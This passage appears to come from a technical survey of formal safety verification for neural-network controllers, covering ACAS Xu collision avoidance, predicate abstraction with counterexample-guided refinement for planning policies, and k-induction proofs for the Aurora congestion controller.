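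On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found a chain in less than a minute. The chain showed only that the rounded loop was unsafe, so Bak and Tran then simulated the flight with the original networks, without rounding, starting from a point in the middle of the chain's set of initial states. The aircraft collided in this simulation too. When the simulated flight is safe, the method halves one of the three grid sizes and searches again.

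They describe four collisions of the unrounded system in detail:

| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Duration | Final separation | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 58 s | 309 ft | The ownship turns as soon as the intruder is in range |
| 114 | 1,100 | 61 s | 254 ft | The ownship turns back into the intruder's path |
| 964 | 1,198 | 75 s | 498.5 ft | The ownship keeps turning right for the last few seconds |
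| 111 | 390 | 159 s | under 500 ft | The advisory switches from weak left to strong right |

The second case is the most worrying. The intruder comes from behind, and the ownship is already clear of its path. Based on the published starting state, the aircraft would have missed each other by about 4,300 feet if the ownship had flown straight. Designers usually judge such a system by whether it reduces the total number of collisions, so a system can do well while causing some itself.

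In the last case, the switch happens when the intruder's direction passes from −180 to +180 degrees. These are the same direction, but as network inputs they are as far apart as possible. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

Random testing would have found some of these problems but not the more extreme ones. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each vertical case. At equal altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. With τ counting down, there were about seven collisions in all 150 million encounters. The fastest ownship in those collisions flew at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision with the ownship flying at 964 feet per second.

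They also prove that repeated searching and refining always ends, either with a proof that some rounded version of the loop is safe or with a real collision in the original. The proof relies mainly on a small ball of initial states that all receive the same advisories and end in a collision. Each second of flight is invertible, so the ball still has non-zero volume when it reaches the collision, and a fine enough partition has a cell that fits inside that region. This result is compatible with the undecidability of safety in general, because proving a rounded loop safe doesn't settle whether the original is safe.

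### The speeds at which the rounded system is safe

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next limited the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a grid of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, the search exhausted all 3.7 million partitions in about 32 minutes. The rounded loop is therefore safe at these speeds for unlimited time, under the assumptions above. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second the proof failed, and refinement led to the third collision in the table.

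This result shows that the search can finish, but the speed range has little practical use. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives 600 knots (1,013 feet per second) as the maximum ground speed in the aviation standards for these systems. Almost the entire proved range lies above that speed.

The proof also has two gaps. First, it checks for collisions only once a second, but two aircraft flying head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, cross the 1,000-foot collision zone in 0.42 seconds. Bak and Tran say that slightly enlarged sets could cover the time between checks. Second, the proof does not cover an intruder that descends to the ownship's altitude and then levels off, because τ then counts down to zero and stays there, which matches neither of the two vertical cases. These gaps do not affect the collisions that Bak and Tran found.

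### Searching forwards through 74 million cells

Julian and Kochenderfer had earlier proved a similar system safe using a graph of whole cells. Because ACAS Xu was not publicly available, they built HorizontalCAS, an open-source system inspired by an early version of it. HorizontalCAS has 40 networks, each with five hidden layers of 25 neurons. They fixed the speeds at 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder, which leaves three continuous variables.

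Their grid has 74.1 million cells, with smaller cells near the ownship. For every cell, network and advisory, the open-loop verifier ReluVal checked whether the network could give that advisory anywhere in the cell. These 14.8 billion queries took 227 CPU-hours. The forward search then started from all cells where τ is 80 seconds. At every step it also added the cells at the edge of the sensor range, because an intruder can appear there at any time.

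By the time τ reached zero, the reachable cells left a clear region around the ownship. The search continued with τ at zero, and the set of reachable cells stopped changing after another 115 one-second steps. The proof guarantees a separation of at least 1,046 feet for unlimited time, so it covers an intruder that levels off at the ownship's altitude. It applies to the networks without any rounding.

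The proof holds only for aircraft that turn at exactly the assumed rates. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed slightly different turn rates, the graph contained a path to a collision. They retrained the networks from a table with a lower penalty for alerts. The new networks passed with deviations of up to 0.2 degrees per second, but they alert more often. The proof also failed with equal speeds and with position errors of up to 5% of the distance. With the position errors, ReluVal needed about 100 times longer, and many cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn, so the graph contained paths on which the advisories keep reversing until the aircraft collide. All of these failures may be false alarms.

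Bak and Tran ran their backward search on the 45 larger networks at the same two speeds. The search proved all 38,400 partitions safe in 60.6 seconds, or at most 2.2 CPU-hours on 128 processors. Most of Julian and Kochenderfer's 227 hours went into bounding the networks' outputs, a step that rounding makes unnecessary. But the faster proof is weaker, because it covers only the rounded controller.

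### Flying the rounded controller

Bak and Tran's positive result applies to the rounded controller, which nobody intended to fly, and they agree that its safety does not imply the safety of the original. However, the rounding is only a small calculation before the network runs, so one could install it in the aircraft. The proof would then apply to the controller that flies, though it would still depend on the remaining assumptions about the aircraft and sensors. Since the method only has to run the networks, it works for networks of any size or type.

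The reply is convincing if the rounded controller performs well enough. Using the original table also involves rounding, since the scores come from the nearest grid point. But Julian and colleagues found encounters in which the networks avoided a collision and the table did not, which they attribute to the networks' smoother transitions between grid points. Rounding loses some of this advantage. Bak and Tran expect the loss to be small in most cases, but they do not measure it for ACAS Xu.

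Christensen and colleagues use the finite grid for a different guarantee, that the system gives the original table's advisory at every grid point. They run each network at all of these points and store the correct advisory in a small extra table wherever the network is wrong. For a version of HorizontalCAS, they check 40 networks at 53,792 grid points each. The best networks are right at 97% or more of the points, and the combined system, called a Safety Net, is almost 1,000 times smaller than the full table.

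This ensures that the compressed system matches the table at every grid point, which is useful for certification. It does not show that the table is safe, because if following the table can lead to a collision, the Safety Net will reproduce that collision. A backward search could in principle look for such cases, because it needs only the advisory in each grid box, which can come from a network, a table or both.

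### Training with the grid in place

Rounding the inputs of a finished controller may make it perform worse, but a controller trained with rounded inputs can adapt to them. In *Learning on Abstract Domains*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give the network the boundaries of the cell containing the state instead of the exact state. For a car at position 0.19 with speed 0.01, for example, the network receives "position between 0 and 0.2, speed between 0 and 0.02". Every state in a cell therefore gets the same action.

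To build the graph, their program runs the network once per cell and over-approximates only the plant. A model checker, which compares a finite graph with a requirement about its paths, then does the rest. It can also prove liveness properties, such as that a car in a valley eventually reaches the top of the hill. The results without disturbances include the following:

| Loop | Requirement | Cells explored | Time | Result |
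|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | stay within 90 degrees | 1,100 | 2 s | proved |
| Mountain car | eventually reach the goal | 1.3 million | 1,154 s | proved |
| Cart-pole | stay within limits | 10 million | 14,869 s | unfinished |
| Platoon of four cars | never collide | 10 million | 21,562 s | unfinished |

The cart-pole and the platoon reached the limit of 10 million cells. Jin and colleagues describe the requirements as verified on the explored part, but an unexplored cell may contain a bad state. The mountain car led to more than a million cells even though it started from a range of positions only 0.0001 wide.

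Coarser cells would shrink the graph but can make the controller worse. Jin and colleagues trained each controller with three cell sizes. The pendulum controller learned equally well with all three, while the mountain car and cart-pole controllers earned lower rewards with coarser cells. With the finest cells, all four controllers eventually earned about as much reward as ordinary ones, although the mountain car and platoon controllers earned less for part of the training. Avoiding the loss of performance therefore requires more cells, and the cart-pole and the platoon already had too many.

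Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, build the rounding into the network as a fixed first layer. On seven control tasks, this added about 1 to 8 seconds to training times of 3 to 50 seconds, and the rewards were comparable to those of ordinary networks. Like Bak and Tran, they cut sets of states at the cell boundaries without expanding them to whole cells, but they work forwards. Their program runs the network once for each piece, moves the piece through the plant, and merges neighbouring boxes to limit their number.

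On one task, Tian and colleagues' calculation proved that the system reaches its goal without entering the unsafe region. Two tools that bound an ordinary network's outputs, Polar and Verisig 2.0, stopped early because their enclosures had grown too large. The comparison is not exact, since the tools analysed different networks of the same size. The calculation also covers only a fixed number of steps.

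## Planning policies: abstraction by predicates, refined from false counterexamples

Predicate abstraction groups states by a few true-or-false statements about them, called predicates, such as "the truck carries at least three packages". States that agree on every predicate form one group, however much they differ otherwise. A grid, by contrast, splits every state variable into ranges, even variables that have little to do with safety.

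Since 2022, Marcel Vinzent and Jörg Hoffmann of Saarland University and their co-authors have applied this technique to planning policies, which are networks that choose the next action in a task such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. Each state consists of whole numbers within fixed limits, so these loops have finitely many states, but usually too many to list.

### Two predicates and four groups

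Suppose a truck collects packages at a depot and takes them across a bridge. Its state consists of the number of packages n, from 0 to 6, and its place b, which is 0 at the depot and 1 on the bridge. It has two actions:

- "Load" adds two packages. This is possible only at the depot and only if n is at most 4.
- "Drive" takes the truck from the depot onto the bridge. From the bridge, it takes the truck to the other side, where it unloads, and back to the depot, so n becomes 0.

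A very small network gives "load" a score of 3 and "drive" a score of 2n + 4b, and the truck takes the action with the higher score. At the depot, it therefore loads if it has zero or one package and drives otherwise. The truck starts empty at the depot. A state is bad if the truck is on the bridge with three or more packages.

The predicates "n ≥ 3" and "b = 1" give four groups, with these edges:

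| From | Action | To | A state that justifies the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, light | load | depot, light | n = 0 becomes 2 |
| Depot, light | load | depot, heavy | n = 1 becomes 3 |
| Depot, light | drive | bridge, light | n = 2 |
| Depot, heavy | drive | bridge, heavy (bad) | n = 3 |
| Bridge, light | drive | depot, light | n = 2 becomes 0 |
| Bridge, heavy (bad) | drive | depot, light | n = 3 becomes 0 |

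To find the edges, the program uses an SMT solver, which decides whether a combination of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. For the edge in the second row, the conditions are:

- b = 0 and n ≤ 2 (the state is in the first group)
- n ≤ 4 and n' = n + 2 (loading is possible and adds two packages)
- n' ≥ 3 (the next state is in the second group)
- 3 > 2n + 4b (the network prefers loading)

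The value n = 1 satisfies all of them, so the edge exists. There is no edge for loading a heavy truck, because 3 > 2n is false when n is at least 3.

As with grid cells, every real step has an edge, so the truck would be safe for unlimited time if no path led from the start to the bad group. But loading and then driving does lead there. This counterexample is spurious, because the path needs the truck to have exactly one package and the real truck always has an even number.

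### Cheaper questions for the solver

P predicates can produce up to 2^P groups, and each pair of groups may need a query for each action. Each query includes the whole network, which adds two cases per neuron. In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) found that Z3, a general SMT solver, built the graph within 12 hours in only a few test cases.

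They made the method practical with relaxed checks, which drop some of the conditions. If even the easier question has no solution, there is no edge, and the program can skip the full query. For each possible edge, it proceeds as follows:

1. Leave out the network, and check whether the action can lead from one group to the other at all.
2. Put the network back, but let the state variables take any real value. Marabou, a solver built for ReLU networks, can handle this version.
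3. If Marabou finds a solution with fractions, split the problem and try again.

For the edge in the second row of the table, Marabou might return n = 1.2, since any n from 1 up to just under 1.5 satisfies the conditions. The program then runs two more queries, one with n ≤ 1 and one with n ≥ 2. The first gives n = 1, which confirms the edge. This is branch-and-bound again, so Z3 never has to handle the network.

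Stopping after step 2 and drawing the edge anyway would also be sound, because extra edges can only cause false alarms, but it was only slightly faster. Checking whether the network chooses a given action anywhere in a group can rule out many edges at once, though this sometimes took more time than it saved.

### Results with hand-picked predicates

Vinzent and colleagues tested this on four planning problems:

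- **Racetrack:** a car must not hit a wall, from any of 1,000 starting states.
- **Blocksworld:** the policy restacks six or eight blocks and must not put too many on the table. A move can fail, which raises the recorded cost of moving that block.
- **8-puzzle:** the policy slides numbered tiles and must keep them out of certain positions. Moves can fail here too.
- **Transport:** a truck delivers packages and must not cross a bridge with too heavy a load.

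The networks trained for each problem had two hidden layers, with 16, 32 or 64 neurons per layer. Each predicate compared one variable with a fixed number. Predicates were added in stages until every state had its own group.

In Blocksworld, the proof succeeded once the predicates described everything except the move costs, which took 40% of all predicates in one instance and 56% in another. With fewer predicates, each query covered a large set of network inputs and took longer, while adding more made the number of groups grow rapidly. In the 8-puzzle, the method proved safety for 4,839 of the 4,900 groups that contain starting states. In Racetrack, it proved nothing until every state had its own group, which left no abstraction.

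They compared the method with three alternatives:

- Listing every state the policy can reach settled Racetrack in less than a second per policy, but ran out of memory (4 GB) on everything else.
- Bounded model checking, which looks for violations within a fixed number of steps, found some short ones. Outside Racetrack it covered at most seven steps in 12 hours, and for some of the largest networks it could not complete a single step.
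- Predicate abstraction that ignores the policy and allows every action was faster with few predicates, because its queries contain no network. With many predicates it was often slower, because a truck or car that can do anything reaches far more groups than one that follows a fixed policy.

The comparison with the first two methods is uneven because they needed no predicates, while this method's designers gave it well-chosen ones. In *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) criticise the manual choice of predicates as significant extra effort and point out that the method also needs the network's weights and a formal model of the task.

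A policy that gets stuck at the first step also counts as safe, because a run stops when the network chooses an impossible action. These policies, however, mostly chose possible actions. In practice, developers often make a policy choose the best of the possible actions, so it can't get stuck in this way. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) extended the method to such policies, at close to the speed it had without this restriction.

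### Replaying the path to find a new predicate

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, chooses predicates automatically by learning from false alarms. It was already a standard technique for ordinary programs when Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, adapted it to neural policies. Their program repeats these steps:

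1. Search the graph for a path to a bad group. If there is none, the policy is safe.
2. Check whether the plant could follow the path's actions from a real starting state to a bad state if the network were ignored. If not, find the first point where this fails, work out what would have had to be true at each earlier step, and add these conditions as predicates.
3. If the plant can follow the actions, take one trace that does so and run the network on each of its states. If the network chooses the path's action every time, the trace is a real violation.
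4. Otherwise, find the first state where the network chooses a different action. The edge exists because the network chooses the path's action in some other state of the same group. Add predicates that separate the two states.

The truck needs two rounds of refinement. In the first false path, the truck loads and then drives. Loading takes the real truck from 0 to 2 packages, and it then drives onto the bridge with 2, which is allowed. The plant's dynamics alone rule out a violation on this path, whatever the network chooses. A violation would require at least 3 packages before driving, and therefore at least 1 before loading, so the program adds the predicate "n ≥ 1".

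The new graph still contains the path load, load, drive. The plant could follow it with 0, 2 and then 4 packages, and would end up on the bridge with 4. This time the policy rules out the path, because with 2 packages the network scores "drive" at 4 and "load" at 3, so it drives. The graph has an edge for the second "load" because the same group includes a truck with one package, and there the network does load. The program adds the predicate "n ≥ 2" to separate the two cases.

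Only three groups are now reachable: empty at the depot, two packages at the depot, and two packages on the bridge. None of them is bad, so the truck is safe for unlimited time.

Step 3 runs the network on a single trace, which avoids a solver query containing one copy of the network for every step. The program may therefore dismiss a path that is a real violation from another starting state. This can add rounds but can't lead to a false proof, because the real violation still has a path in every later graph.

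### Twenty-seven policies

The 2023 experiments started with no predicates and gave the program 12 hours per policy. They left out Racetrack, which is small enough to list, and added a version of Blocksworld with four blocks. The results with the refinement method described above were:

| Problem | Policies | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | Time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 s to 7.0 h |
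| 6 blocks | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 min to 1.6 h |
| 8 blocks | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 min to 8.1 h |
| 8-puzzle | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 min to 11.7 h |
| Transport | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 s to 1 min |

The longest successful proof was for an 8-puzzle network with 64 neurons per layer. It took 66 rounds and 128 predicates, and only 12 of the rounds were due to the policy. Except in Transport, the policy typically accounts for few of the rounds, because a program that starts without predicates must first find predicates that describe how the plant works.

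When searching the graph, the program first explores groups that already agree with the bad condition on most predicates, so that it finds false paths quickly. Without this ordering, it reached a verdict on seven fewer policies. A cruder version of step 4, which separates the network's state from all other states at once, was faster on many easy policies but solved three fewer overall.

Vinzent and colleagues also translated the policies into the input language of nuXmv, a general model checker, and ran six of its methods. None proved any policy safe, although five of the six can do so in principle. Among the unsafe policies, the best nuXmv method was 10 to 22 times faster than their own tool on the block and puzzle policies, but 11 to 189 times slower on Transport. All six violations took at most four steps, so the experiments don't show how well either tool finds violations that take more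 steps.

### Predicates that fit the network

The predicates in step 4 describe the network's behaviour crudely. Suppose a network switches actions where x + y exceeds 7. This boundary is a slanted line, but each added predicate compares a single variable with a fixed number, so the predicates can only approximate it with a staircase. They also involve every variable in which the two states differ, including variables the network may hardly use.

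In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to add only predicates about relevant variables. Their program starts at the state that justified the edge and moves some of its variables partway towards the other state. If Marabou proves that no such change alters the network's choice, those variables are irrelevant. The program looks for the smallest change at which at least one variable becomes relevant.

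The experiments compared seven variants on 18 policies, with ten runs each using different random choices. Fewer predicates came from policy-caused failures, as intended, but more came from plant-caused ones, so the total was usually about the same. No variant was clearly best. On nine policies, even choosing variables and split points at random took roughly as long as the best variant.

The results depended heavily on luck. One network for eight blocks, which the earlier experiments had left undecided, now had a proof. But with the original choice of predicates, its ten runs averaged about 80,000 seconds, counting each timeout as 86,400, so only one run finished. A different random choice might therefore have changed the result of seven undecided policies in the table above.

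### Bounding the probability of a bad state

All these proofs treat failed moves as if an opponent decided when they happen. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) keeps the probabilities and computes bounds on the chance of ever reaching a bad state. Unlike the bounds of Bacci and Parker, these have no time limit.

A single path is no longer enough as a counterexample. To show that the risk exceeds 10%, the program may need many unlikely paths whose probabilities add up to more than 10%. These paths must also start in the same state. Two real paths with a probability of 6% each prove a risk of 12% only if one starting state allows both. If each needs a different starting state, the program adds predicates that separate those states. On eight policies, the set of paths grew to more than 10,000.

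These tests used modified tasks in which chance alone could cause a violation, for example when a block drops onto the table. The program finished analyzing 16 of 32 policies within the limits of 12 hours and 4 GB. For five others, it narrowed the risk to a range less than 30 percentage points wide, but for ten it established only that the risk was between 10% and 100%. Policies restricted to possible actions were harder to analyze, with 9 of 13 unfinished, compared with 7 of 19 without the restriction.

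The 16 completed analyses show that the method can measure risk, but they didn't find a safe policy. The worst-case risk was at least 95% in ten of them, and the lowest across all 16 was between 17% and 19%. General probabilistic model checkers did much worse, and only Storm finished on any policy.

### When refinement ends

With finitely many states, refinement always ends, because each round separates at least two states that were in the same group and no group can be smaller than a single state. The truck has 14 states and began with four groups, so it could have needed at most ten rounds. This guarantee has little practical value for larger problems. The 8-puzzle has 362,880 arrangements of its tiles, even before counting the move costs, and verification of the undecided policies ran out of time long before reaching the theoretical limit on rounds.

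With real-valued states, refinement may never end. Take the braking cart, which starts at p = 0 with v at most 0.5 and halves its speed at every step. Suppose the only predicate is the bad condition, p > 1. The graph has an edge from the good group to the bad one, because a cart at 0.9 with speed 0.5 crosses the limit. The real cart gets no further than 0.5 in its first step, so this path is a false counterexample. Working backwards from p > 1, the program adds the predicate p + v > 1.

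The next false path takes two steps and leads to the predicate p + 1.5v > 1. The ones after it lead to p + 1.75v > 1, p + 1.875v > 1 and so on. Each new predicate rules out false paths one step longer. But the starting group still contains some impossible cart that would cross the limit one step later, so the graph always has another false path.

The coefficients of v approach 2 but never reach it. With the predicate p + 2v > 1 from the hand proof, the proof would succeed immediately, but working backwards from the bad states never produces that predicate, however many rounds the program runs.

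In 2023, Vinzent and colleagues wrote that the approach could in principle handle continuous states, and their 2026 paper still lists this as future work. A better way of choosing predicates could solve the cart example, but no refinement method can correctly decide safety for every real-valued loop, because the problem is undecidable. A tool for these loops needs either a time limit or a way to guess the predicate that the sequence of predicates is approaching.

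## Internet congestion control: induction over traces of k steps

Working backwards from the bad states never produced the predicate that the braking cart needs. K-induction, which adds no predicates, assumes that the requirement has held for k states in a row and checks whether the next step can break it. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built this method into whiRL 2.0, a tool for verifying networks that manage computer systems. Their main example is Aurora, which controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet.

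### A network that sets a sending rate

Congestion control means choosing how fast a computer sends data. If it sends faster than the connection can carry, packets wait in buffers along the way and are lost once the buffers are full. If it sends too slowly, it wastes capacity.

After each change of rate, Aurora's sender records three statistics:

- The latency gradient shows whether delays are growing or shrinking.
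- The latency ratio is the average delay divided by the smallest delay so far, so it is at least 1.
- The sending ratio is the rate at which packets leave divided by the rate at which they arrive. A ratio of 2 means that half of them are not getting through.

The network's input is a sliding window of the last ten sets of statistics, or 30 numbers. A positive output raises the sending rate, a negative one lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged. The sender then adds a new set of statistics to the window and drops the oldest.

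In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (2021), Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues prepared Aurora for verification by replacing its smooth activation function, which many verifiers can't handle, with ReLU and retraining the network. The retrained network has one hidden layer of 48 neurons and performed about as well as the original.

### Copying the network k times

Eliyahu and colleagues' tool, whiRL 1.0, uses bounded model checking. It makes k copies of the network, one for each state of a trace, and links them by the transition rule. A network verifier, Marabou, then looks for a solution to

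I(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (B(s₁) ∨ … ∨ B(sₖ)).

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", I(s) means that s is an initial state, T(s, s') means that s' can follow s, and B(s) means that s is bad. A solution is a trace of at most k states that reaches a bad state. If there is no solution, the first k states of every trace are good, but later states may be bad.

The loop that multiplies x by 1.1 at each step fails at step 8, its ninth state, so the search first finds the violation at k = 9. The slower version fails at step 694, so it would need 695 copies.

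Each copy of Aurora adds 48 neurons, so the number of combinations of neuron cases can grow as 2^(48k).

### Base case and step case

K-induction adds a second check. Let P(s) mean that s meets the requirement. In the form given by Su, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *CIII*, a proof has two parts (⇒ means "implies"):

- **Base case:** I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₂, sₖ₋₁) ⇒ P(s₀) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁)
- **Step case:** P(s₀) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ⇒ P(sₖ)

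The base case uses bounded model checking to show that the first k states of any trace are good. The step case requires that any k good states in a row, starting from any state, are followed by another good state. If both hold, the state after the first k is good, then the one after that, and so on for the whole trace, however long it is. With k = 1, this is the ordinary check of an inductive invariant.

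The truck from the planning example shows how a larger k can help. It must not drive onto the bridge with three or more packages. At the depot, its network loads two packages if the truck has zero or one, and otherwise drives.

- For k = 1, the step case fails, because a truck at the depot with three packages is in a good state and then drives onto the bridge.
- For k = 2, it fails because a truck with one package loads two more and then drives.
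- For k = 3, it succeeds. Only a truck with one package can load up to three or more, and no earlier state leads to a truck at the depot with one package. Loading leaves at least two, and returning from the bridge leaves none.

The base case also holds for k = 3, since the truck starts empty, loads two packages and drives onto the bridge with them. The truck is therefore safe for unlimited time, and the proof needed only the requirement itself.

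### Why the braking cart defeats every k

A counterexample to the step case is a sequence of k good states followed by a bad one. If the loop can reach the first state of the sequence, the violation is real. Otherwise, no real trace contains the sequence, and the counterexample doesn't show whether the loop is safe. The step case leaves out the initial states, so checking it can't show whether the first state is reachable.

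The cart must never pass position 1, and its network halves the speed at each step. A cart at p = 1 with a small positive speed v is still in a good state, but one step later it is at 1 + v. Stepping backwards, the cart was at 1 − 2v with speed 2v, before that at 1 − 6v with speed 4v, and so on. All these earlier states are good. With v = 0.0625, this gives a counterexample for k = 4:

| Step | Position p | Speed v | p + 2v |
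|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.0625 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 1.0625 (bad) | 0.03125 | 1.125 |

The real cart can have speed 0.5 only at position 0, so it never reaches the first state in the table. For larger k, a smaller v gives a longer stretch that starts closer to position 0. With k = 10, the stretch starts at a position of about 0.002 with speed 0.5. The step case therefore fails for every k, even if the solver is restricted to positions of at least 0 and speeds of at most 0.5.

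For systems with finitely many states, requiring the states in the stretch to differ ensures that some k is large enough. This doesn't help with the cart, because the states in these stretches already differ.

Adding the invariant from the hand proof, v ≥ 0 and p + 2v ≤ 1, solves the problem at k = 1. The invariant rules out the counterexamples because p + 2v exceeds 1 in all of them.

### When every state is an initial state

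For Aurora, Eliyahu and colleagues treat every possible window of statistics as an initial state. They require the congestion controller to behave well from any starting point because it has to cope with sudden changes, such as a new route or other senders joining.

This makes safety a property of a single pass through the network. Suppose a state is bad if the window shows heavy packet loss and the network does not lower the rate. Any such state is an initial state, so bounded model checking finds it at k = 1. If no bad state exists, no trace can reach one, so an open-loop verifier can decide safety without checking longer traces.

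Lowering the rate one step late may be acceptable, however, and never lowering it is not. This is a liveness requirement, and a single state can't violate it, so here several steps do matter. Let G(s) mean that the good event happens in s. whiRL 2.0 looks for k consecutive states that all lack it (¬ means "not"):

T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬G(s₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(sₖ).

If there is no solution, the good event recurs forever, because any infinite trace can be cut into blocks of k states and each block contains the event. The proof needs no base case because the check covers blocks that start anywhere.

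Such a proof also shows that the good event happens within k states, which is a stronger claim than liveness. The method fails when the good event always happens but can take arbitrarily long. Suppose the braking cart may start at any speed, and the good event is a speed below 0.01. The cart always slows to below 0.01, but if it starts at 0.01 · 2^k, it goes through k states first, so there is a solution for every k.

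whiRL 1.0 tries to refute liveness by searching for a trace that returns to an earlier state without the good event occurring, since the loop could then repeat this cycle forever. This search can miss violations in which no state repeats. The braking cart, for example, never comes to a complete stop and never returns to an earlier state. Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge that bounded model checking can't detect such cases.

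whiRL 2.0 combines both methods. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it first looks for a violation and then tries a proof by k-induction, until one succeeds or time runs out.

### Results for three systems

For Aurora, conditions are "excellent" when delays are within about 1% of the minimum and no packets are lost. They are "poor" when delays are just as low but the sending ratio is at least 2, which can happen on a connection with small buffers. Both tools were also tested on two other networks, Pensieve, which chooses the quality of the next few seconds of a video, and DeepRM, which decides which of five queued jobs a computing cluster should start next, or whether to wait.

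| System | Requirement | whiRL 1.0 | whiRL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | excellent conditions: eventually change the rate | no violation up to k = 10 (seconds) | not reported separately |
| Aurora | excellent conditions: eventually raise the rate | refuted at k = 2 (seconds) | reported as proved at k = 2 (seconds) |
| Aurora | poor conditions: lower the rate at once | refuted at k = 1 (seconds) | – |
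| Aurora | poor conditions: eventually lower the rate | no violation up to k = 8, then timeouts | proved at k = 5 (about 4.5 hours) |
| Pensieve | fast downloads: do not stay at the lowest quality | refuted for k = 2 to 8 | – |
| Pensieve | slow downloads: lower the quality | no violation up to k = 8 (up to an hour) | weaker version proved at k = 1 (about 20 minutes) |
| DeepRM | free resources, small jobs: do not wait | proved (seconds) | proved for any resource use (seconds) |
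| DeepRM | no free resources: wait | refuted at k = 1 (seconds) | proved that it never waits if all jobs are identical (seconds) |

The fourth row shows the clearest gain. The proof at k = 5 covers traces of any length, whereas whiRL 1.0 took hours for k = 7 and 8, hit a 24-hour limit for k = 9 and 10, and did not cover longer cycles.

A k-induction check can be much harder than a search for a cycle with the same k. A cycle of two states has only six numbers to choose, because the same two sets of statistics alternate through the whole window. Five consecutive windows of ten sets contain 14 different sets, or 42 numbers.

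### A proof and a refutation of the same requirement

The second row contains a contradiction. Eliyahu and colleagues found that, under excellent conditions, Aurora can cycle between two states and keep lowering its rate until it reaches the minimum. Repeating the cycle gives traces of any length in which the rate never increases, so k-induction should fail for every k. Yet Amir and colleagues report a proof at k = 2, and the formula in their appendix requires a positive output.

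The two results can't both be right for the same network and the same requirement. Most likely, the proof is about the weaker requirement in the first row, that the rate eventually changes. Amir and colleagues say they proved two liveness properties that whiRL 1.0 could not verify. That description fits "eventually change" and "eventually lower", but not a property that whiRL 1.0 had refuted. Their slides for an October 2021 talk also list "eventual change" and "eventual increase" as separate properties. The two teams may instead have used differently trained networks.

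If the weaker reading is right, the result shows little, because any nonzero output counts as a change. An Aurora that always lowered its sending rate under excellent conditions would satisfy the property.

### How much the other proofs cover

The Pensieve proof is narrower than its description suggests. It shows only that the network does not choose the highest of its six quality levels, whereas whiRL 1.0 had looked for cases where slow downloads never bring the quality down to the lowest level. The proof assumes that the viewer has four seconds of video left to play and that the last eight downloads all took the same time. It checks 111 such times, from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1, so it excludes histories in which download times vary. With k = 1, it also does not cover how one choice affects the next.

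whiRL 1.0 refuted a Pensieve requirement by finding cases, for videos of 12 to 36 seconds, where viewers would receive every segment after the first in the lowest quality even though downloads were fast. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that training penalised interruptions so heavily that the network became too cautious. They also warn that their models omit the manual rules that override the network in some of these systems.

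For DeepRM, Amir and colleagues used abstraction instead of k-induction. They let the inputs for processor and memory use take any value and proved that, with five identical jobs in the queue, the network always ranks starting job 2 above waiting. This explains the earlier results, since the network correctly starts a job when resources are free only because it starts one regardless. The violations found by whiRL 1.0 were therefore typical behaviour, not rare exceptions.

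Among these proofs, only the ones for Aurora use stretches of more than one state.

### The missing model of the internet

One could object that these proofs are hardly about a control loop, since the models contain almost no plant. For Aurora, the transition rule requires two successive windows to agree on the nine sets of statistics they share, but the newest set can be almost anything. Eliyahu and colleagues also link the newest set to the rate that the network chose. However, the network's inputs are ratios and gradients, not the rate, so this link seems to put no limit on the next input.

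This helps the proofs because the model is an over-approximation that includes every real connection, whatever its capacity, buffers or other traffic. Nobody has to model the internet accurately, and the result still holds if a route changes during a connection.

Violations are less certain, because the model may allow sequences of statistics that can't occur. The cycle in which Aurora keeps lowering its rate under excellent conditions looks realistic, since sending less data does not cause congestion. A violation that requires delays and losses to fluctuate sharply in a particular pattern is less convincing without a test on a simulated connection.

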